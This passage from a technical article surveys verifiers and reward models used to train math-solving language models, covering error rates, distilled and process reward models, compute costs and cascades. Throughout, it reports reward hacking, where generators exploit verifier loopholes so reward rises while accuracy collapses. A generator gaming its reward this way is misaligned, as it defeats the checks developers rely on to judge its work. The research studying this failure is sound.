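The reward rises throughout, but accuracy peaks at about 92% in round 4 and then collapses. If the verifier had only selected among the original solutions, solutions of the third kind would have made up 2.6% of those it accepted, and few people would have noticed them. The ordinary false acceptances are far more common at the start but do no lasting harm, because the verifier still accepts correct solutions more often.

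In practice, many systems penalise the generator for drifting far from its starting point, and a generator may never produce the third kind of solution. If the generator does produce such solutions, and its reward rises without a matching rise in accuracy, researchers call this reward hacking.

### Random errors and exploitable ones

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning and concludes that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate.

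If errors are random, the average difference in reward between a correct and a wrong solution is

$$J = q - f,$$

where $q$ and $f$ are again the rates at which the verifier accepts correct and wrong solutions. For the first two kinds of solution above, $J$ is 0.6. A theoretical analysis by Rad and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi cite, predicts that the generator learns at a speed proportional to $J$. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse.

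Some generators tolerate a lot of random error. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, also in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which the theory doesn't predict. The type of error matters too. Rad and colleagues trained generators on programming tasks with $J$ fixed at 0.3, and the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with no errors.

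Exploitable errors are much worse. Egashira and colleagues built arithmetic tasks with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer with one particular feature. In the worst case, the generator's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a generator trained with a correct checker. When the checker made the same kind of error only half the time, the generator didn't exploit it. Likewise, in the calculation above, if the verifier accepted the third kind of solution 50% of the time instead of always, correct solutions would earn more reward and displace it.

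### How often do verifiers err?

Gupta and Joshi collected error rates for several types of verifier. The last column gives the corresponding $J$.

| Verifier | False acceptance | False rejection | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as verifier, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a discriminative reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

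The first two rows come from one study by Cai and colleagues. The third comes from a separate test whose wrong solutions were artificially corrupted, so its low false acceptance rate may not hold for a generator's natural mistakes. The language model and the reward model have similar values of $J$ but opposite weaknesses, and the reward model's weakness is safer for training.

The survey gives no comparable pair of rates for process reward models (PRMs), but it includes an experiment in which Tiwari and colleagues trained a generator against a PRM and then rephrased the generator's solutions. Rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward, which means much of what the generator learned was a style that the PRM scored highly.

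All these rates describe a verifier's behaviour on a fixed set of solutions, but training changes the solutions. *Variation in Verification* found that verifiers reject a much smaller share of wrong solutions when the generator is strong. Successful training strengthens the generator, so the false acceptance rate may rise during training. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

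### Checkers that know the answer

Most reinforcement learning on mathematics takes its reward from answer matching. *From Accuracy to Robustness* is the most thorough study of what happens when a small model does the matching.

The researchers first tested three widely used rule-based checkers on a fixed set of 8,000 answers, which several generators had produced for problems from four training datasets. GPT-4o decided whether each answer matched the reference, and on 1,000 of the examples its decisions agreed almost perfectly with those of two human annotators. When the checkers accepted an answer, they were right more than 99% of the time, but on average they rejected 14% of the correct ones. They did worse with stronger generators, whose answers to hard problems come in more varied forms. On a dataset of general science questions, they rejected between 42% and 65% of the correct answers.

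A small model can recover some of the correct answers that the rules reject. In the hybrid design, the rules check every answer first, and the model checks only the ones they reject. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model not trained as a checker, the share of correct answers that were accepted rose by about three percentage points, while precision stayed around 98%.

The researchers then trained a generator, Qwen2.5-7B, for 550 steps, using 1,024 problems per step and eight solutions to each problem. That makes about 4.5 million solutions to check, which is why a small verifier is appealing. The table shows how each verifier did on the answers that the rules had rejected, and the generator's highest average accuracy on six mathematical benchmarks during training. Before training, that average was 41.0%.

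| Model placed after the rules | Source of its training labels | Precision | Recall | Generator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Not trained as a checker | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6% |
| general-verifier, 1.5 billion parameters | Gemini 2.0 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.0% |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | GPT-4o, with some human review | 0.90 | 0.78 | Not reported |

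The untrained checker added 2.3 points over the rules alone and made training 25.7% slower. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, the same model after fine-tuning for the task, was the better checker on the fixed test, but surprisingly, it lost most of the benefit when used as a reward.

To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o judge the generator's answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. For about 450 steps, the fine-tuned checker's rewards agreed with GPT-4o's judgments. Then the checker's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's ratings fell steeply, and accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed. The 55.6% in the table was measured before the collapse, so it understates how much accuracy a developer would lose by letting the run finish.

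The same thing happened on other data. On a second mathematical dataset, the reward and GPT-4o's assessment diverged at about step 400, and the generator's best accuracy was 55.5%, below the 58.7% it reached when trained with rules alone. On science questions, they diverged after about 200 steps, and the generator finished at 35.9%, slightly worse than before training.

#### Did learning from a larger model cause the failure?

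All three of the fine-tuned checkers in the table learned from a larger model's labels, but in different ways.

To train R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, the researchers had a 32-billion-parameter model write eight answers to each of 1,000 problems. The small model then wrote eight judgements of every answer, and the researchers kept those that agreed with GPT-4o's verdict. After removing duplicates, they had about 20,000 examples. The small model therefore learned from its own rationales, and GPT-4o supplied only the verdicts used to filter them.

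Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, trained general-verifier on answers and judgements by Gemini 2.0. They distilled Gemini because they considered it too expensive for large-scale reinforcement learning. The training data came from about 230,000 questions in many subjects.

In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every training example twice, with a different prompt each time. People reviewed the harder mathematical items and those whose two labels disagreed. The roughly 37,000 original examples came from 15 models, and the researchers added variants in which the same answer appeared in a different form.

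Only the first of these checkers failed during training, so distillation alone doesn't explain the failure. The generator trained with general-verifier beat the one trained with rules alone on all three datasets. With xVerify-3B-Ia, the reward never differed from GPT-4o's assessment by more than 0.004, and the generator's accuracy on the AIME 2024 exam was still at its peak of 21.7% in the last steps.

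*From Accuracy to Robustness* attributes the difference mainly to the output format. xVerify is discriminative, so it writes no rationale that a misleading answer could distort. The results of a separate test on deliberately invalid answers fit this explanation. Across the six main categories of these answers, xVerify-3B-Ia accepted at most 1.1%, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B between 10.6% and 35.0%, and general-verifier between 3.6% and 28.5%.

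But format can't fully explain the difference, because general-verifier also writes out its reasoning and held up during training. The variety of the training data may matter too. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B was trained on answers from a single model to 1,000 problems, while the other two were trained on much more varied material. General-verifier may also have held up only because this generator never found its weaknesses. The researchers suggest this explanation for the untrained checker, which also accepted many invalid answers but caused no collapse. A stronger generator might exploit both verifiers.

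A larger verifier isn't reliably safer. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of the invalid answers on average, but Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted 12.0%, more than some much smaller models. In adversarial tests that Gupta and Joshi review, average false acceptance rates reached 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 80.6% for Llama-3-70B.

Raising a verifier's accuracy on a fixed test also improves the trained generator less than one might expect. According to Gupta and Joshi, replacing a rule-based checker with xVerify, which is far more accurate, improved the generator by only 0.8 points. TinyV, another 1.5-billion-parameter model, checks only the answers that the rules reject. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased the time per step by 6%, though its false acceptance rate is unknown.

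Occasional access to a correct verifier helps, but a generator that has found a loophole may need it often. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic tasks, using a correct verifier on every tenth step was enough to turn a permanent stall into a delay, but preventing a complete collapse required one on every second step.

### A teacher and its own student as the reward

The most direct test of distillation is to train one generator against the teacher verifier and another against the student. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did this for verifiers that are given the reference answer.

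The teacher was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. While it supplied the reward in a preliminary training run, the researchers saved its verdicts on 160,000 solutions, about half of them to mathematical problems. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reproduce the verdicts. Because the model generating the solutions improved during the run, the solutions varied in quality and format, which the researchers expected to make the student more robust.

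The researchers next trained new generators on 30,000 other problems using three reinforcement learning algorithms. The table shows accuracy on 9,000 school mathematics questions. Before training, the generator scored 43.4%.

| Reward | REINFORCE | REINFORCE++ | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 57.2% | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Teacher, 72 billion parameters | 62.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Student, 7 billion parameters | 62.5% | 62.0% | 63.0% |

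A generator trained against the distilled student was about as accurate as one trained against the teacher. Without distillation, a 7-billion-parameter judge produced a generator with 58.8% accuracy, compared with 62.7% for the teacher, and distillation closed nearly all of that gap. As Su and colleagues extended training from 20,000 to 100,000 problems, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 65.0% with the student as the reward, while with the rules it peaked at 63.1% and then fell to 51.7%.

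This is good evidence that a small model can replace a large one in answer matching, but the teacher also graded the final test. If the student had inherited the teacher's habit of accepting certain wrong answers, the test would have counted those answers as correct, though the teacher's grades did agree closely with GPT-4o's. The experiment also doesn't test whether a student can judge a solution when nobody knows the answer.

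### Process reward models as the reward

PRMs work without a reference answer, but they are riskier as rewards. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the student that learned from consensus-filtered labels. The paper trained two generators on MATH problems, using either an exact check of the final answer or the product of the PRM's step scores as the reward. Its own method, also called VeriGate, combines the two.

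| Reward | 1.5B generator, GSM8K | 1.5B generator, MATH-500 | 7B generator, GSM8K | 7B generator, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 71.1% | 39.8% | 92.3% | 61.7% |
| PRM only | 31.2% | 14.2% | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% | 92.3% | 62.3% |

With the PRM as the only reward, the smaller generator's accuracy on GSM8K was less than half of what it reached with the exact check. The larger generator lost little accuracy. Its size may have protected it, but the researchers also trained only a LoRA adapter for it, while they trained all of the smaller generator's parameters. Using an adapter may have limited how far the larger generator could drift.

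#### Using the PRM only where the exact check is silent

The exact check also has a weakness, because the generator learns nothing from a problem when all eight solutions are wrong. Every reward is then 0, so every advantage is 0. If each solution has a 5% chance of being right, this happens with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter generator produced no correct solution for 45.6% of the MATH problems, and after one pass through the data, still 39.9%.

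VeriGate uses the PRM only for these problems. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the exact check alone decides the reward. If all the answers are wrong, each step $k$ gets the sum of the PRM's scores from that step to the end,

$$c_k = \sum_{l=k}^{K} r_l,$$

and its advantage is the difference between $c_k$ and the average over all steps in the group, divided by the standard deviation. A PRM that is equally generous to every attempt therefore gives none of them an advantage.

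Using the sums can penalize a valid step more than a faulty one. Because the scores are positive, the sums always shrink towards the end of a solution. With the step scores from Tim's problem (0.99, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.60), they are 2.29, 1.30, 1.20 and 0.60. If all eight attempts had these scores, the advantages would be about +1.55, −0.08, −0.24 and −1.23, so the valid subtraction at the end would get the largest penalty and the faulty second step almost none. The sums still worked better than the plain step scores in the researchers' tests, perhaps because the attempts in a real group differ.

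Restricting when the PRM applies prevented most of the damage. Even with the simple product of step scores, the restriction raised the smaller generator's GSM8K accuracy from 31.2% to 71.0%. VeriGate's own scoring method reached 67.7% without the restriction.

The improvement over the exact check is much smaller. Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains of 20% and 12% for the two generators, but small benchmarks with low scores dominate these averages. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.6. With the smaller generator, a GRPO variant without a PRM reached 44.4% on MATH-500, compared with 41.6% for VeriGate.

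The researchers also trained the smaller generator only on 2,969 MATH problems it had never solved. The exact check gave almost no reward on these problems, and the generator reached only 20.0% on MATH-500. It did far better with the PRM, even though the PRM's reward is imperfect, reaching 36.4% with the PRM alone and 35.0% with VeriGate.

Solutions by the generator trained only on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored an average of 0.51 from that PRM but 0.03 from the Math-Shepherd PRM. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Both generators were right less than 2% of the time, so the higher score from the Qwen PRM didn't reflect better answers. Comparing scores from two PRMs takes little compute and can warn of inflated scores when exact answers are unavailable.

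#### Labels that produce a more robust reward

The choice of training labels can also make a PRM more robust. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, 2026) trained two PRMs from the same 14-billion-parameter model on the same PRM800K solutions. The supervised PRM learned from human step labels. The unsupervised PRM learned from the model's own probabilities for where the first error lies, without labels or reference answers.

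Each PRM provided the reward for training three generators. The table shows accuracy averaged over MATH-500 and two harder benchmarks. An asterisk marks a result from the last usable checkpoint, because at least one run collapsed before training ended.

| Generator | Exact check | Supervised PRM | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8%* | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | Collapsed within 50 steps | 54.3% |
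| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | Collapsed at about step 30 | 48.6%* |

With two of the three generators, the unsupervised PRM lasted the whole run and beat the exact check. With the third, Qwen2.5-7B, it failed at about step 100, later and less severely than the supervised PRM. Adding the exact check for 10% of the problems did not reliably prevent or delay a collapse.

The unsupervised PRM isn't especially accurate as a verifier, with an average F1 of about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. A verifier's ProcessBench score alone therefore isn't enough to determine whether it will provide a good reward.

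Gadetsky and colleagues then tested whether the robustness came from the training method or from the labels. They trained a third PRM of the same size with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on step labels from the unsupervised PRM. When they used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, the severe failure seen with the PRM trained on human labels did not occur, although the generator still learned a milder way to get undeserved reward. So a student can inherit both its teacher's robustness under training pressure and its teacher's remaining weakness.

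That experiment covers one generator and a student as large as its teacher. For verifiers that judge solutions without a reference answer, there seems to be no published comparison between using a large teacher and using its smaller student as the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B would be a natural student to test, since the 72-billion-parameter judge used in labeling its training data is freely available. Without such a comparison, we can't tell whether the collapse in the VeriGate experiments came from the student's small size, its training labels, or a weakness that the judge shares.

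## When is it better to call the large verifier directly?

Calling the large verifier directly makes more sense for small jobs and for problems on which a distilled student's verdicts are unreliable. By the rough estimates below, the savings from running the student cover the one-time cost of distillation after about one thousand to ten thousand problems, provided the student judges well enough to replace the teacher. Small verifiers can also cost more to run than expected for their size.

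### What one judgement costs

Kang and colleagues found that their 1-billion-parameter Llama model writes an average of 574 tokens for each MATH solution, 611 for the code check and 4,431 for the generative verification. The last figure is probably the total for the eight rationales that T1 averages, at about 554 tokens each. Generative verification takes nearly eight times as many tokens as writing the solution. With 64 samples per problem, the model writes about 37,000 tokens of solutions and 284,000 tokens of rationales.

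A discriminative verifier only reads the solution. A language model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so we can compare the computation for all these options on one scale. In the table below, one unit is the computation the 1-billion-parameter model needs to write a solution. The estimates leave out the text of the problem and assume that a larger model's rationales are as long as the student's.

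| Way of judging one solution | Tokens read | Tokens written | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM, 1 billion parameters | 574 | 0 | 1 |
| Code check, 1 billion | 574 | 611 | 2.1 |
| PRM, 7 billion | 574 | 0 | 7 |
| Generative verifier, 1 billion, eight rationales | 574 | 4,431 | 8.7 |
| Generative verifier, 32 billion, one rationale | 574 | 554 | 63 |
| PRM, 72 billion | 574 | 0 | 72 |

T1's generative student needs more compute than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the larger model that taught T1's PRM. The larger model would also be faster than the table suggests, because it can read a whole solution at once, while the student has to write its tokens one after another.

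The student's clearest advantage is that it needs less memory, which Kang and colleagues emphasise for phones and other devices with limited memory. At 16 bits per parameter, a 1-billion-parameter model takes up 2 gigabytes, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, and a 72-billion-parameter model takes up 144 gigabytes. T1's generative verifier needs even less additional memory because it is only an adapter on the generator.

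In T1, the verifier that used the most compute was also the least useful. The table below shows the total compute for writing and judging each solution, for the Llama model on MATH-500 with 64 samples.

| Method | Computing per sample | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 1 | 45.8% |
| Code checks only | 3.1 | 52.4% |
| Code checks and PRM | 4.1 | 53.2% |
| Generative verifier only | 9.7 | 45.4% |
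| Code checks and generative verifier | 11.8 | 50.6% |

Kang and colleagues calculate that the code check adds only 14% to the tokens needed for verification, and T1 keeps its lead after they correct for this. The percentage is small because the generative verifier already uses so many tokens. With a PRM, the code check triples the compute for verification, although the accuracy figures suggest that the extra compute is worthwhile.

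### When distillation pays for itself

Suppose a developer needs $D$ teacher judgements to train the student and later ranks $n$ solutions to each problem. A judgement costs $c_T$ with the teacher and $c_S$ with the student, and $F$ stands for the other one-off costs. Distillation becomes cheaper than calling the teacher after

$$N = \frac{D\,c_T + F}{n\,(c_T - c_S)}$$

problems.

T1's teacher wrote about 60,000 rationales for the MATH dataset. If we ignore $F$ and $c_S$, using the teacher to rank 64 samples per problem would take the same number of judgements after about 940 problems (60,000/64).

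Adding the student's compute changes this only moderately. The size of GPT-4o-mini isn't public, so suppose the teacher has 32 billion parameters and writes one rationale per solution. From the first table, $c_T$ is 63 units and $c_S$ is 8.7. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much compute as reading it, so training the student and sampling the solutions it learns from add about 11% to the compute for labelling. The break-even point rises to about 1,200 problems, slightly fewer than the GSM8K test set contains.

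The number of samples per problem matters more. With four samples instead of 64, distillation breaks even after about 19,000 problems. With 64 samples, it breaks even after only 240 problems if the teacher has to average eight rationales to rank solutions well.

Other recipes need very different amounts of one-off computing. ThinkPRM's 1,000 rationales would cover 64 samples for each of about 16 problems, although its teacher wrote more rationales than the filter kept, and the filter relied on human labels. GenPRM's teacher judged about 47,000 solutions, enough to cover about 730 problems at 64 samples each, but the pipeline also needed 32 to 128 completions from every step. If each solution has eight steps and each step gets 64 completions of 300 tokens, the completions take about 12 times as much computing as the teacher's judgements. This raises the break-even point to roughly 9,500 problems,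 before counting the computing needed to run the student.

A busy service would quickly pass any of these figures. But the calculation leaves out engineers' time and failed training runs, and a developer who switches to a stronger generator may have to pay for new labels. The calculation also assumes the student's verdicts are as useful as the teacher's. A student that adds nothing to majority voting, as happened with T1's generative verifier on MATH-500, never recovers its training cost.

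### More solutions or more checks?

Verification also competes with simply sampling more solutions. Studies often compare a verifier with majority voting at the same number of solutions, which treats the verifier as free. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two at the same total computing. If a rationale is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution, then $S$ solutions with $V$ rationales each cost

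$$C = S(1 + \lambda V),$$

measured in solutions. With $\lambda = 2$, checking 16 solutions 32 times each costs as much as writing 1,040 solutions.

Their main verifier was distilled on MATH problems using Zhang and colleagues' method. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated the solutions and was also the student, while GPT-4o wrote the training rationales. On 128 test problems, the verifier matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions, but it needed eight times as much compute once they included the compute for generating its own rationales.

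The table shows how much more compute the verifier needed than voting did, both to match voting and to reach the verifier's largest reported gain.

| Generator and verifier | Test | To match voting | Largest gain | For that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen2.5-7B, distilled | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
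| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, untrained | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

In every row, voting is the better use of a small budget. But it stops improving at around 128 solutions, so a developer with a larger budget has to use the rest on something else. Verification helps most on hard problems. On the hardest level of MATH, the distilled verifier improved on voting by up to 30% in relative terms.

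Some of the figures probably overstate how much compute the verifier needs. Singhi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 2 because they allowed rationales twice as many tokens as solutions. In T1, a rationale seems to have been about as long as a solution, which would nearly halve the compute. Singhi and colleagues also used plain best-of-N, and weighted voting might have made better use of a weak verifier. On the other hand, the gains are small for such large budgets. If the 3.8% gain is in percentage points, it amounts to five of the 128 problems.

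The experiments support distillation over prompting a small model to verify. The distilled Llama verifier matched the accuracy of the undistilled one with up to 16 times less compute, because each of its rationales was more reliable.

Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget $C$ between generating solutions and verifying them. For the distilled Llama verifier, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of rationales per solution in proportion to $C^{0.39}$. With 16 times the budget, this means sampling about five times as many solutions and about three times as many rationales for each.

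### Reading and writing at equal cost

Singhi and colleagues compared generative verifiers only with voting, not with discriminative verifiers. We can roughly compare the two kinds of verifier by combining the ProcessBench scores reported earlier with compute measured in the same units. The table assumes solutions of 574 tokens and GenPRM judgements of 2,800 tokens.

| Verifier | Type | Computing | ProcessBench F1 |
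|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Discriminative | 7 | 73.5 |
| GenPRM-1.5B, one judgement | Generative | 9 | 57.3 |
| GenPRM-7B, one judgement | Generative | 41 | 75.2 |
| GenPRM-1.5B, eight judgements | Generative | 60 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Discriminative | 72 | 78.3 |
| GenPRM-7B, eight judgements | Generative | 280 | 80.5 |

When the compute budget is small, the discriminative verifier is clearly the better choice. The 1.5-billion-parameter generative student uses slightly more compute than the 7-billion-parameter PRM and scores 16 points lower. With eight judgements, the student uses more than eight times as much compute as the PRM and still scores 10 points lower.

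For larger budgets, the two types are closer. Two judgements by GenPRM-7B would use about 75 units, nearly the same as one reading by the 72-billion-parameter PRM, and would probably score between 75 and 80. GenPRM-7B also needs only a tenth of the memory. But the discriminative models had far more training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of writing out the checks.

### A large verifier for a small generator

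A large model might cost less as a verifier than as a solver, because a verdict can be shorter than a solution. *Variation in Verification* tests this on 181 fairly easy mathematical problems.

| Who solves | Who verifies | Accuracy | GPT-4o tokens | Qwen3-4B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Nobody | 93.8% | 0 | 551 |
| GPT-4o | Nobody | 95.2% | 483 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-4o | 95.4% | 193 | 551 |

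With GPT-4o as the verifier, the 4-billion-parameter generator performed as well as GPT-4o did when solving the problems alone, and GPT-4o wrote 60% fewer tokens. A developer who runs the small model on their own hardware and pays for GPT-4o by the token could save a good deal of money.

The saving depends on how many solutions GPT-4o judges. The token counts are for one solution, while the accuracy is the chance that a solution picked at random from those accepted among 64 samples is correct. A system can reach that accuracy by submitting the first solution GPT-4o accepts, which will usually be the first or second, since the generator is nearly always right. If GPT-4o judged all 64 samples, it would write about 12,400 tokens per problem, 26 times as many as it needs to solve the problem itself.

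GPT-4o also has to read the 551-token solution before judging it, so it processes more tokens in total as a verifier than it writes as a solver. Verification is still cheaper for most customers because commercial providers usually charge less for input tokens than for output tokens. But it improves on the small model alone by only 1.6 points, or about three problems.

The study also gives a way to choose between a small verifier and a large one. The developer has both judge a sample of solutions with known answers, half of them correct, then averages each verifier's accuracy on the correct solutions and its accuracy on the wrong ones. If the two verifiers' averages are close, the small one is the better value. In one trial, this method correctly identified Qwen2.5-7B as the better choice for the hardest problems and GPT-4o for somewhat easier ones. The same test would work for a distilled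 student and its teacher.

### Large models that score without writing

A large model can also judge work without writing a rationale. *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (Chegini and Feizi, 2026) uses an ordinary language model this way, with no verifier training. A small generator writes several candidates for the next 20 tokens, and the large model calculates how likely it would have been to write each one. The generator then continues from the best-scoring candidate.

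The simplest score is the large model's average log-probability per token, $\ell_{\text{large}}$. A better one subtracts the small model's:

$$\text{score} = \ell_{\text{large}} - \ell_{\text{small}}.$$

Suppose the generator has three candidates for its next words about Tim's cable problem.

| Candidate | Small model | Large model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
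| "The bundle costs 8 dollars" | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| "The bundle costs 16 dollars" | −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.1 |

The large model assigns a higher probability to repeating the question, which is safe but useless, than to giving the correct price. Ranking answers by the difference between the two models' probabilities puts the correct price first, because the large model assigns it a higher probability than the small model does.

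Chegini and Feizi compared this method with a search guided by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which needed a large set of step labels for training. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen generator with eight candidates at each point. The scorer was Qwen2.5-32B. Minerva Math is a set of university-level problems.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 74.0% | 56.6% | 21.3% |
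| Best-of-N, ranked by the 32B model's probabilities | 79.6% | 55.8% | 15.8% |
| Search guided by the 72B PRM | 86.0% | 64.2% | 25.0% |
| Search guided by the difference score | 85.7% | 63.2% | 32.7% |
| The 32B model solving alone | 94.8% | 78.0% | 50.0% |

The untrained scorer did about as well as the PRM on two tests and better on the third. With a stronger, 7-billion-parameter generator and a 72-billion-parameter scorer, the PRM scored 1.5 points higher on average across five tests.

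The last row is a problem for the method, because the scorer would have done much better, with less computing, by solving the problems itself. On MATH, the guided solutions were about 492 tokens long, so the 32-billion-parameter model had to read about 3,900 tokens of candidates per problem, while solving a problem alone took 385 tokens. The method can still save time, because the large model reads the candidates in about 25 batches but would have to write the 385 tokens one by one. With the 7-billion-parameter generator, the guided search nearly equalled the large model on average, with 63.7% against 64.1%.

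The large model's probabilities were a poor way to rank finished solutions. On MATH, best-of-N accuracy fell from 55.8% with eight samples to 52.6% with 32, while majority voting rose from 56.6% to 63.0%. Chegini and Feizi conclude that the large model has to intervene before the generator commits to an error. But they also found that the large model gave higher average probabilities to longer steps, regardless of quality, which is why they compare chunks of equal length. Finished solutions differ in length, so this bias may have caused the poor ranking.

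Some training methods also need only a very short judgement. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, had a judge read a small generator's solution and answer only "Yes" or "No". The reward comes from the probabilities of these two words:

$$r = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No})}{\tau}\right),$$

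where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\tau$ controls how sharply the reward reacts. Rewards below a threshold become zero. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.3, the reward with $\tau = 1$ is 0.67.

Answering in a single token greatly reduces how much a verifier has to generate during reinforcement learning. The training run in *From Accuracy to Robustness* had about 4.5 million solutions to check. At T1's 4,431 tokens per solution, a generative verifier would generate about 20 billion tokens, while a single-token judge would generate about 4.5 million.

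Shen and colleagues used this reward on problems without known answers and exact checks on problems with known answers. The combination improved generators with fewer than 1 billion parameters by 5 to 10 points over exact checks alone, and a 6.7-billion-parameter generator by about 1.5 points. Before training, they compared judges with only 8 to 12 billion parameters, so "large" here means large relative to the generator. The method also gives up the benefit of written checks.

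### Cascades

A cascade uses a small model for most cases and a large one for the rest. With a distilled verifier, the student might decide alone when its score is below 0.2 or above 0.8 and send everything in between to the teacher. If it sends 20% of the solutions to the teacher, the average compute per solution is one student call plus a fifth of a teacher call.

The teacher can correct the student's mistakes only on solutions the student sends it. Suppose the student accepts 18% of wrong solutions, 12% with a high score and 6% with a doubtful one. If it sends just the doubtful ones, even a perfect teacher could reduce false acceptance only to 12%. The discriminative verifier that gave Tim's 42 dollars a score of 0.999 would never have sent that solution to the teacher. Verifiers such as ThinkPRM, whose scores cluster near 0 and 1, would send few solutions.

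Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured this weakness in a related design, where a small model solves each problem and a commercial OpenAI model checks the answer without access to the correct one. The user gets the small model's answer if the verifier accepts it; otherwise, a stronger model solves the problem again. They call the verifier's false acceptance rate its blind spot.

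With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier on GSM8K, the false acceptance rate rose from 12% for a solver with 0.5 billion parameters to 55% for one with 14 billion. The differences among the three largest solvers, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, were within the margin of error. The rise is consistent with *Variation in Verification*, which found that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect. Stronger solvers also make fewer errors, so a higher false acceptance rate doesn't necessarily give users more wrong answers, but it can. For example, if a solver is wrong on 60% of questions and the verifier accepts 12% of its wrong answers, users get wrong answers to 7% of the questions. If a stronger solver is wrong on 20% and the verifier accepts 55% of its wrong answers, they get wrong answers to 11%.

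On difficult MATH problems with a 7-billion-parameter solver, using a stronger verifier reduced the false acceptance rate from 42% with GPT-4o-mini to between 5% and 9% with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers, although only 39% were wrong. Rajput and colleagues argue that this cancels the saving the cascade was built to achieve.

Most of those rejections were justified, however. If GPT-4.1 caught 95% of the errors, about 37 of its 46 rejections per hundred answers were correct and about nine were false. Even a perfect verifier would have rejected 39. The larger problem is that the solver fails so often. Suppose verifying takes 193 tokens and solving takes 483, as in the GPT-4o test. The cascade then uses 193 + 0.46 × 483, or about 415 large-model tokens per problem, 14% fewer than if the large model solved every problem. If the verifier rejected only 6% of the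 answers, the cascade would use 222 tokens and save 54%. Cascades are therefore most useful when the small model is usually right.

#### Training on the rejected cases

Each rejection also produces a better answer that could serve as training data. Rajput and colleagues fine-tuned solvers with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on these corrections, expecting the solvers to improve and the cascade to become cheaper with each round. Instead, the solvers got worse with every teacher tested, including one from the same model family, and repeated training eventually made them fail completely. This probably happened because the rejected problems were the hardest and the corrections were in an unfamiliar style.

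As the 7-billion-parameter solver got worse on GSM8K, the verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, so the system did not detect the decline. The true rate of wrong answers reaching users ranged from 14% to 32%. It was about 13% without any training, so the estimate was far too low from the start.

Rajput and colleagues also explain why even a working training loop would leave some errors. If the solver is wrong at rate $q_0$ and the verifier accepts wrong answers at rate $\beta_0$, a share $q_0\beta_0$ of all answers is wrong but accepted. These errors never become training examples, so their share can fall only if the solver's general improvement happens to fix them.

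In a simulation of this idea with a simple classifier in place of a language model, the share $q_0\beta_0$ was 33%, and training reduced the errors reaching users only to 25%. When accepted answers were added to the training data, the figure was 30%, because the classifier also learned from its accepted mistakes. Using four verifiers with unrelated weaknesses reduced it to 14%, but language models would probably help less as verifiers because their mistakes overlap.

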